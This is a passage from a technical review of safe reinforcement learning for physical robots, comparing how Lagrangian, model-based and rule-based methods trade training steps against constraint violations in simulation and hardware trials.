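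This saves some tuning, but it makes the budget depend on how rewarding the unsafe actions are. A factory that can tolerate one collision a month would instead need a method that keeps to that fixed limit. In the simulated tests, Honari and colleagues also still tuned the starting value of λ separately for each task, using values from 10 to 1,000.

Other features of the method may help more directly. It keeps a second buffer that contains only violations, so the cost critics see these rare events more often. It trains two cost critics and uses the higher prediction as the target, and it ends each episode at the first violation. In simulation, a smaller share of training episodes ended in a violation than with ordinary SAC-Lagrangian on three of five tasks, and a larger share on the other two. The share was 0.4% instead of 66% when an arm had to push a box without toppling it, but 31% instead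 of 10% when a car had to drive in circles between two walls.

Honari and colleagues trained the coffee-pouring policy on the arm and, separately, in a simulator, then tested the simulated policies on the same arm. The policy trained on hardware did about as well as the others, although noisy sensors and motor limits slightly reduced its performance. Adding a penalty for acceleration in some of the simulated runs raised the success rate. Counting spills as violations made the movements less jerky, even without a reward for smoothness.

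The paper describes training on the arm as a separate run and does not mention starting from a policy trained in simulation. The trial shows that a Lagrangian method can learn this task on a physical arm, but neither the paper nor Honari's thesis reports how many steps the training on the arm took or how many collisions and spills occurred during it.

### Policies that trained elsewhere

A short search for hardware trials since 2025 found none that trained SAC-Lagrangian, WCSAC, LAMBDA or SafeDreamer on a physical robot. Two of LAMBDA's successors, SOOPER and SBSRL, have trained on a physical race car, but both rely on an earlier policy or stored data. In most other work, the policy runs on a robot only after training is over.

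In an earlier example, a wheeled robot called Jackal had to drive to a series of goals without hitting walls, obstacles or pedestrians. In *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Heo and colleagues trained all their methods for 4 million simulated steps and tested the finished policies on the real robot. SAC with PID control of the multiplier λ had a cost of 19.8 in a simulated room with two obstacles, 83.8 when four pedestrians were added, and 27.6 on the real robot. A multiplier that suits one place may therefore be much too low in another.

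Lee and colleagues' own method trains one policy for many values of λ, which the policy receives as an input, and searches for a suitable value after training. On the real robot, its cost was only 3.7, and its reward was similar to that of the other methods. Lee and colleagues point out that the random values of λ used during training often produce unsafe behaviour, even late in training. That matters little in a simulator but would make the method a poor choice for training on hardware.

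More recent studies also train policies in simulation before running them on a robot. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines the entire task through constraints, so that multipliers replace hand-set reward weights, and runs the trained policy on the robot without further learning. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) combine PPO with an augmented Lagrangian. After training in simulation, their policy assembled gears on a real robot with a higher success rate and lower peak forces. PPO's need for millions of steps is not an obstacle here because they all take place in simulation.

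World-model methods can also move the trial and error off the robot. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a Franka arm whose world model learned from six hours of movements under human remote control. PPO then improved the policy entirely inside the model. On three tasks, the policy's success rate on the real arm started at 50–55% and rose by 20 to 40 percentage points. The method has no cost constraint. *SafeDojo*, which trains with predicted costs, completed real manipulation tasks in 76% of trials and did so safely in 70%, so some of its successes involved unsafe contact. The number of trials was small.

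### How robots learned on hardware in 2026

Researchers who do train on the robot now tend to rely on demonstrations and simple geometric rules. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, present AutoSERL, an off-policy method that learned six tasks on real arms in 8 to 45 minutes each. It has neither a cost budget nor a Lagrange multiplier. Before training, a person records one successful movement and marks two points on it. One is a safe place to retreat to, and at the other the tool is in firm contact with the object. Training then works as follows:

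1. At each step, the system measures the distance from the arm to a section of the recorded path, which moves forward over time.
2. If the arm is more than 2 cm away, a motion planner brings it back to within half a centimetre, unless this would mean going backwards along the path.
3. If the arm makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, it moves to the safe point and replays the recorded movement from there.
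4. Once an episode succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches all interventions off.

The recorded path stays clear of obstacles, so an arm that follows it closely should avoid them too. The first two comparison columns below give the time each method needed to succeed in all 50 test episodes. In HIL-SERL, a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary. SERL has no such help. The last column shows its successes after the same training time as AutoSERL. Both started with 20 demonstrations.

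| Task on a real arm | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min | 20 of 50 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging up a hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 6 of 50 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0 of 50 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0 of 50 |

These times are short partly because the tasks start within about 20 cm of the goal. The permitted range of motion is also tiny. In the plug task, the gripper cannot leave a box of 6 by 6 by 17 cm or rotate more than about half a degree in either direction. These limits may prevent as many accidents as the interventions do, but the study does not test them separately. It reports no collisions or other violations during training.

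The rules can also cause problems. When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed only the recovery step, the robot learned less well than with plain SERL, because the planner sometimes steered it into positions where it nearly got stuck. In the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined if the interventions never stopped, because the policy came to depend on them. A single demonstration also covers few of the ways a more varied task can go wrong.

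The rules work from the first training step, before a cost critic would have learned anything. This is a stronger argument for them than the claim that constrained methods often need several robots and special equipment. That claim is true of systems in which one robot supervises another, but SAC-Lagrangian needs only a cost signal.

A safety layer between the policy and the motors has the same advantage if the dangerous region is known in advance. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) reports a test of one such layer, ATACOM, on a physical arm that played air hockey. ATACOM used the position of the table and the limits of the joints, and it prevented every violation at every training stage tested. Without it, the policy violated the limits heavily, and more often after longer training, even though it had learned only from safe demonstrations. Because the policy learned by imitation,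 this result does not show how well the layer works during random exploration.

*SLAC* (2025), which is unrelated to Safe SLAC, instead has the robot first learn a set of basic movements in simulation, with penalties for collisions, excessive force, large actions and abrupt changes. The real robot then learns its task by choosing among these movements, so its early mistakes should be milder than those caused by random motor commands. The penalties were the same for all tasks, but they shape the movements only before real training begins and can't account for objects that weren't in the simulator.

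### Delay, wear and missing cost signals

Simulators usually leave out several problems, including delay, that help to explain why so few Lagrangian methods have trained on robots. A critic is trained on the assumption that the current state and action determine what happens next, but on Minitaur, some effects of earlier commands had not yet appeared. Haarnoja and colleagues found that this made learning significantly worse, so they added the last five observations and actions to the policy's input, which grew from 12 numbers to 112. Delay can also make a cost critic attribute a cost to the wrong action. At 50 steps a second, a collision signal that arrives 40 milliseconds late appears two steps after the action that caused it.

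Measures that reduce wear can add to the delay. The filter on Minitaur's motor commands had a cutoff of 5 Hz, and a filter of this type delays commands by about 30 milliseconds, or one and a half control steps. In the 2018 trial, Haarnoja and colleagues instead smoothed the actions only during the first 50 attempts, when the movements were wildest. They also kept the motors compliant, which softens impacts but makes the legs follow commands less exactly.

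A simulator can report every contact, but a real robot needs a sensor for each kind of harm. Minitaur's tilt was easy to measure and gave a reasonable warning of falls, but it did not show whether a fall had damaged the motors or legs. The markers on the Sawyer arm's cube showed whether the camera could see the cube, but did not detect contact with the obstacles. AutoSERL's rules use only distance, so an arm that presses too hard while staying close to the recorded path triggers no response until it has stopped making progress. A Lagrange multiplier would also fail to respond to excessive force if the cost signal did not include force.

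Resets take up much of the training time. In the 2018 trial, training took two hours, but 160,000 steps at 50 a second account for only 53 minutes. Using fewer steps therefore does not shorten training proportionally if the robot still falls as many times and needs 12 seconds to get up after each fall. Automatic resets also need to work from almost any position. Minitaur's simple build made its stand-up controller fairly easy to design, but an automatic reset would be harder to design for a humanoid or for an arm that has knocked a cup off the table.

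The robot keeps moving while its networks learn, so each update has limited time. Minitaur took 50 control steps a second with two gradient steps per control step, which left 10 milliseconds for each gradient step. An ordinary workstation could keep up because the networks were small. At the same control rate, CAL's usual 20 updates per step would leave one millisecond each, and a single LAMBDA update took half a second on its developers' hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues ran the robot and the training on separate computers, with the robot using the latest available policy. The robot then never has to wait for an update, but it may keep repeating a mistake for a while after the data that could correct it have reached the replay buffer.

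## Whether fewer training steps mean fewer violations in total

The main hardware trials have no published violation totals, so the evidence on this question comes from simulators. Several simulation studies counted violations throughout training, but some counted unsafe steps, some counted falls, and others counted whole episodes over the limit. Some compared methods after the same number of steps and others once each method had learned the task, a choice that can reverse which method has fewer violations.

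### The break-even point

Total violations equal the number of training steps *T* times the cost rate ρ. A method that learns in fewer steps therefore has fewer violations as long as

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{fast}}}{\rho_{\text{slow}}} < \frac{T_{\text{slow}}}{T_{\text{fast}}}$$

Suppose the slow method trains for 10 million steps at a cost rate of 0.025 and commits 250,000 violations, while the fast method needs only 1 million steps.

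| Cost rate of the fast method | Its violations in 1 million steps | Share of the slow method's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 25,000 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 100,000 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 0.40 | 400,000 | 160% |

The fast method loses its advantage if its cost rate is ten times as high, which means a quarter of its steps are unsafe. Unconstrained training can produce rates this high. In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues trained a humanoid with unconstrained PPO on a task with a speed limit, and the finished policy had a cost of 1,153 per episode, with episodes of at most 2,000 steps.

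If the cost of a step is 0 or 1, the cost rate can't exceed 1. A method that needs less than a fortieth of the steps of a slower method with a cost rate of 0.025 will always have fewer violations in total, even if every one of its steps is a violation. A method that needs a third or a tenth of the steps can still have more violations in total if its cost rate is high enough.

### Steps and rates in comparisons with on-policy methods

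*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest saving in steps. The robot plans eight steps ahead with four or five learned models, using much the same selection rule as SafeDreamer. A predicted step counts as unsafe if any model predicts an unsafe state. On the Point robot's easier goal task in Safety Gym, the method converged after 10,000 steps, of which 5,000 were random and 5,000 used planning. The on-policy TRPO-Lagrangian needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues call their approach 40 times more sample-efficient, but their figures give a factor of 400.

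The planner averaged 16 violations in its first 10,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues don't give a total for TRPO-Lagrangian and say only that it was several orders of magnitude higher. TRPO-Lagrangian's budget was 10 violations per 1,000-step episode, so at exactly that rate it would have had 40,000 violations in 4 million steps. A planner that violated the constraint on every one of its 10,000 steps would have had a quarter as many.

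CAP, the method in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also plans with a learned model. It raises each predicted cost according to the model's uncertainty *u*:

$$\hat{c}(s,a) + \kappa\, u(s,a)$$

The weight κ changes after each episode based on the real cost, as a Lagrange multiplier does. With κ = 1, a step with a predicted cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.3 counts as a cost of 0.5. In this study, a violation is a 1,000-step episode whose cost exceeds the limit.

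In one task, a half-cheetah must run without exceeding a limit on average speed. CAP trained for 100,000 steps and had 1.7 episodes over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost the same reward (1,437 against 1,456), but it took 1 million steps and had 108 episodes over the limit. In the other task, a racing car seen from above must never skid. FOCOPS, an on-policy method, earned a reward of 23.4 after 1 million steps and skidded in 581 episodes. CAP earned 21.7 after 200,000 steps and skidded in 93 episodes.

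For LAMBDA, multiplying the cost rate by the number of steps gives about 34,000 violations on PointGoal1 and 36,000 on CarGoal1. LAMBDA's cost rate, averaged over its six tasks, was about 15% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. If that ratio held on the tasks where LAMBDA used a tenth as many steps as PPO-Lagrangian, it had about 11% as many violations, with several times the reward.

The table shows the effects of the number of steps and the violation rate separately. Each entry is the on-policy method's figure divided by the model-based method's, so a number above 1 favours the model-based method. The entries for TRPO-Lagrangian are based on the assumption that its average cost equalled its budget.

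| Comparison in simulation | Steps | Violation rate | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust planner and TRPO-Lagrangian, Point robot | 400 | about 6 | about 2,500 |
| CAP and PPO-Lagrangian, half-cheetah | 10 | 6.4 | 64 |
| CAP and FOCOPS, racing car | 5 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| LAMBDA and PPO-Lagrangian, Point and Car goals | 10 | 0.9 | about 9 |
| CAP with κ = 0 and PPO-Lagrangian, half-cheetah | 10 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

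In the first four rows, the shorter run accounts for most of the reduction. The last row is close to the break-even point. With κ fixed at zero, the planner treats its model's predictions as exact, and 80 of its 100 episodes broke the speed limit, compared with about 11% of PPO-Lagrangian's 1,000. Another 35 episodes at the planner's rate would have eliminated its advantage, and its policy was still at 198 against a limit of 152 when training stopped.

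These comparisons let each method train for as long as its designers thought necessary. But after 100,000 steps each on the half-cheetah task, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS had no episodes over the limit, compared with CAP's 1.7, because their robots had not yet learned to run fast enough to break it. Their rewards at that point were less than half of CAP's.

### Same number of steps, different totals

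Yu and colleagues also plot violations against the number of steps. Their four simulated tasks involved moving a cart without dropping the pole on it, flying a small quadrotor within a height limit, or reaching goals without entering hazard zones. Each violation ended the episode. In five repetitions of each task, the model-based methods had fewer violations than the model-free ones, which included SAC-Lagrangian. Yu and colleagues attribute this to sample efficiency.

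The curves can be compared at the same number of steps, so shorter training can't explain the lower totals. The model-based methods must have reduced their failure rate sooner. Sample efficiency can therefore reduce violations in two ways, because the robot needs fewer steps and its failure rate drops earlier in the run. How early it drops depends on how quickly the method learns what is dangerous, which may differ from how quickly it learns the task.

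Their own method, DRPO, had the fewest failures on all four tasks. It predicts the worst breach that will follow an action, as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and checks whether

$$\mu(s,a) + k\,\sigma(s,a) \le 0$$

A negative breach is a margin of safety, such as the distance to the nearest hazard zone. Suppose the predicted margin is 30 cm, a breach of −30 cm, with a standard deviation of 20 cm. With *k* = 1, the breach plus *k* standard deviations is −10 cm, and the robot takes the action. With *k* = 2, the sum is +10 cm, so a second policy, trained only for safety, chooses the action instead. When Yu and colleagues varied *k* between −1 and 3 without this second policy, higher values led to fewer unsafe episodes in training and hardly changed the reward. Adding either the uncertainty term or the second policy to a basic version of the method also reduced failures, and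 adding both reduced them most.

Liu and colleagues controlled for even more variables. Their baselines used the same learned models, data collection and 10,000 steps as the robust planner, but subtracted a penalty for predicted violations from the reward instead of first discarding unsafe plans. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps.

| Simulated task | Robust planner | Penalty, cross-entropy search | Penalty, random search |
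|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier goals | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder goals | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, easier goals | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, harder goals | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods search near a hazard. Suppose the search keeps the best 12 of 500 plans, and only five of the 500 are safe. The robust planner continues its search from those five. The penalised version also keeps seven unsafe plans, which shift the average towards the hazard, and the next round of the search starts from that average. The penalised methods earned slightly more reward, partly because the shortest route to a goal often leads through a hazard zone.

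MBPO (model-based policy optimization) provides a similar comparison. It trains soft actor-critic mostly on short sequences from learned models, which makes it very sample-efficient, but it has no term for safety. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, add one and call the result SMBPO. A state that the engineer has marked as unsafe, such as a fall, pays −*C* for ever in the model's predictions. They derive how large *C* has to be:

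$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

*H* is the number of steps within which an unavoidable failure must occur. If rewards lie between 0 and 5, *H* is 10, and the discount is 0.99, then *C* must exceed 0.53, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 53 at the moment of failure. A robot that earns 5 on each of ten steps and then falls gets a discounted total of about zero, roughly the same as if it had stood safely and earned nothing.

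Thomas and colleagues plotted reward against the total number of failures on four simulated walking and running tasks, with five repetitions, to show how many times each method fell before reaching a given reward. SMBPO reached similar or higher rewards than the model-free safe methods with far fewer failures. MBPO had competitive sample efficiency but failed more often than SMBPO.

A further test used hand-set values of *C*. Larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower learning, so within this one algorithm, the safer settings were less sample-efficient.

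### Fast learners that overshoot in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured learning speed and overshoot in the same runs. They compared PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, FOCOPS and P3O, which raises its penalty on cost by a fixed percentage whenever the policy is over budget. They trained each method for 500 million simulated steps on eight tasks, with ten repetitions. All four methods are on-policy, so the results are not direct evidence about replay buffers or world models.

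Reward efficiency is the average reward over the whole run, divided by the best final reward that any of the constrained methods achieved on the task. A policy that improves steadily and reaches that reward only at the end scores 0.5. One that gets there in the first fifth of the run and stays there scores 0.9. The safety measure is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget *d*:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\,dt$$

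Ĉ(*t*) is the cost per episode after *t* steps. If the budget is 25 and a policy has a cost of 100 for the first tenth of training and then stays within the budget, the result is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID version. It learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. It also overshot the most on every task where any method overshot, except Point Circle, in which a robot circles inside a boundary. On the humanoid task with a speed limit, its average overshoot was more than the full budget of 25. If every episode had lasted the full 2,000 steps, the overshoot would total over 6 million units of cost.

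The overshoot does not show in the finished P3O policy, whose cost on the humanoid task was 19.3, within the budget. It did not lead to a higher reward on that task either, since P3O ended with 1,626 and PPO-Lagrangian with 2,443. P3O may overshoot because its penalty starts too low. The penalty's weight begins at 0.01 and rises by 10% at a time, so it takes 49 consecutive increases to reach 1.

This comparison uses equal numbers of training steps, so it doesn't reflect any violations P3O could avoid by stopping earlier. A team that trained only until the robot reached a certain reward might still see fewer violations with P3O on some tasks. If P3O needed half as many steps but had 1.5 times the violation rate, it would have three quarters as many violations.

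Tomilin and colleagues also compared SAC-Lagrangian with PPO-Lagrangian on four tasks, again for 500 million steps each, and found neither better overall. SAC-Lagrangian's final policies met the budget on all four, but they reported only final cost for this comparison, not violations during training. The settings also favoured computing speed, with SAC-Lagrangian making one update for every 64 new transitions, whereas Ha and colleagues made two updates per step on Minitaur.

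### The claim of 126 times fewer violations

*Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 126 times fewer violations during training. Its method adds a network, called the regulator, to an off-policy algorithm. The regulator multiplies each part of an action by a number between 0 and 1 before the robot carries it out. If the policy proposes motor commands of 0.8 and −0.5 and the regulator returns 0.5 and 1, the robot executes 0.4 and −0.5. Training rewards the regulator for lowering the predicted cost but penalises it for shrinking actions, because the easiest way to avoid violations would otherwise be to stop the robot moving.

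Dawood and colleagues got this factor by comparing the regulator on TD3 against an on-policy method (PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier) on the simulated Walker robot. SAC-Lagrangian is not among their five baselines. They don't state how many steps each baseline took on the running tasks, so readers can't tell how much of the factor comes from sample efficiency.

The baseline closest to SAC-Lagrangian is Safety Editor, in which one soft actor-critic agent proposes actions and another edits them. The table shows each baseline's cumulative cost as a multiple of the regulator's.

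| Simulated robot | PPO with PID, against TD3 regulator | Safety Editor, against TD3 regulator | Safety Editor, against SAC regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 60.1 | 24.8 | 16.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 19.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Swimmer | 34.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Walker | 126.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The SAC regulator's advantage over Safety Editor, another off-policy method, is mostly a factor of one to three, and on Walker the regulator had about twice as many violations. Much of the factor of 126 therefore seems to reflect the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. The tasks also suit the method, because their only constraint is a speed limit and smaller motor commands usually mean lower speed, whereas a robot that has to brake hard for a person needs a large command.

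One of their tests follows a single method through training, so it gives more direct evidence about the value of stopping early. These figures come from the version without added sensor noise.

| Training steps | Reward per episode | Violations so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,961 | 6 |
| 300,000 | 2,558 | 79 |
| 500,000 | 2,492 | 199 |
| 700,000 | 2,533 | 282 |
| 900,000 | 2,501 | 388 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,571 | 412 |

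The reward hardly changed after 300,000 steps, but violations continued at roughly one in every 2,000 steps. If training had stopped at 300,000 steps, the robot would have avoided about 80% of its violations and lost less than 1% of its reward. However, a low total after few steps proves little. The violation rate in the first 100,000 steps was less than a seventh of the later average, presumably because the robot was still learning to move fast.

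### What the theory guarantees

Some mathematical results do limit violations over a whole training run, but they depend on conditions that robots with neural networks rarely meet.

The bound by Müller and colleagues on strong regret, in which safe episodes don't cancel unsafe ones, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Cutting a run from 10,000 episodes to 1,000 therefore lowers the guaranteed limit on total overshoot by a factor of only about three, because the bound allows the largest overshoots early in the run. The bound applies to a single algorithm with finite sets of states and actions and a known safe policy, so it can't be used to rank different methods.

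*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* contains a stronger result, that with high probability every policy used in training satisfies the constraint. The proof starts from a limit on how far the model can mislead:

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{T},\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(c_t + \gamma\beta\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the true expected cost of the policy. The right side is an average over sequences that the model *T̂* generates, with an extra charge for the model's possible error *u*. The constant β reflects how much future cost a single wrong prediction can conceal. If a policy meets the limit even with the extra charge, it also meets the limit in reality. For a finite number of states |*S*| and actions |*A*|, the proof uses

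$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

where *n* is the number of times the robot has tried the action in that state, *K* is the number of training episodes and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

The CAP paper tests its method on a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves, for 30 rounds of 500 steps. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives *u* ≈ 10.3/√*n*. By the end of training, the robot has tried each move on each square only about 59 times on average, so *u* is about 1.35. The difference between probability distributions that *u* measures can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is still uninformative at this point. With costs of at most 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, β can be as high as 100, which would make the penalty for uncertainty more than 100 times the largest possible cost of a step. The paper acknowledges that the formula may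 rule out every policy.

In practice, CAP uses κ/√*n* with an adjustable κ. In 100 random grids, this version never used a policy that exceeded the limit, while the version without an uncertainty penalty averaged about ten such policies in 30 rounds. This result is only experimental, because the proof doesn't cover the adjustable version. Even the proven version limits only the expected cost of each policy, so single episodes could still exceed the limit.

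Thomas and colleagues prove that their method chooses safe actions under a different set of conditions. The same action in the same state must always have the same result, every unavoidable failure must follow within *H* steps, and the model must output a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The proof also covers only states in which some action looks good enough under the most pessimistic prediction, and there may be no such action far from familiar states. Using the worst prediction made the robot too cautious to explore, so in their experiments they averaged the predictions of several models instead, which removed the pessimism the proof relies on.

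### What the counts leave out

Off-policy and model-based methods usually begin with random actions. Liu and colleagues' robust planner needed 10,000 steps, half of them random, and they don't say whether its 16 violations include any from the random phase. Yu and colleagues count violations from their random phase, so some of their curves start above zero. CAP used 1,000 random steps for the half-cheetah, which moves too slowly under random control to break the speed limit. It used 5,000 for the racing car, which skids on about 159 steps per episode under random control. If the published count of 93 episodes with skidding leaves out the random phase, the total rises only to about 98. Leaving out a large stored dataset would affect a count far more.

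Methods with similar violation totals can differ in final performance. In the racing task, PPO-Lagrangian had 101 episodes with skidding after 200,000 steps and still 101 after 1 million. It had learned to stand still, and its final reward was −3.2. Its violation rate over the whole run fell to a fifth during those extra steps, although its driving did not improve. CAP had nearly the same total but learned to drive.

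Published violation totals normally leave out the runs used to tune a method's settings. For their model-free baselines, Thomas and colleagues tried three values for each of two shared settings, and four values of a further setting for some methods. If an engineer tested the nine combinations and then the four extra values on a physical robot, and each run had as many violations as the final one, the total including tuning would be about 14 times the published figure. SMBPO needed a comparison of only two planning horizons, which would be an advantage on hardware. The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In CRAX, narrowing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods on a pushing task to about 81, from a range of 25 to 34.

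In CAP's grid experiments, the versions with a fixed κ had an average cost below the limit from the second round on, but they kept producing policies that exceeded it throughout training. The average covered 100 different grids, and a κ high enough to keep the cost below the limit on most of them was too low on some.

Averages over a few runs are also imprecise. Tomilin et al. found that with three runs, the 95% confidence interval around a final score extended about 40% above and below the average, compared with 22% for five. The studies by Liu et al. and Dawood et al. each used three runs. The planner's average of seven violations on the Car robot's easier task comes from only about ten episodes per run, and a robot stuck in a hazard zone for two seconds could add 100 violations.

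Counting episodes with violations can hide large differences in how much damage a robot would do. After 200,000 steps in the racing task, unconstrained PPO had skidded in 196 episodes and CAP in 93. But the latest PPO policy skidded on 225 steps per episode, and the latest CAP policy on 0.4. Ending each episode at the first violation also distorts the count, because the simulated robot returns to a safe starting position at once, whereas a real one may have to get itself out of the hazard first.

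The violation counts don't measure how much harm each violation does, and a simulated robot is reset undamaged after every fall. A physical robot with a bent leg moves differently, so its replay buffer and world model no longer match how it moves, and it may need extra training steps to adapt. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to let a real robot violate constraints repeatedly to collect the unsafe data their method needs, and they recommend training in a simulator first.
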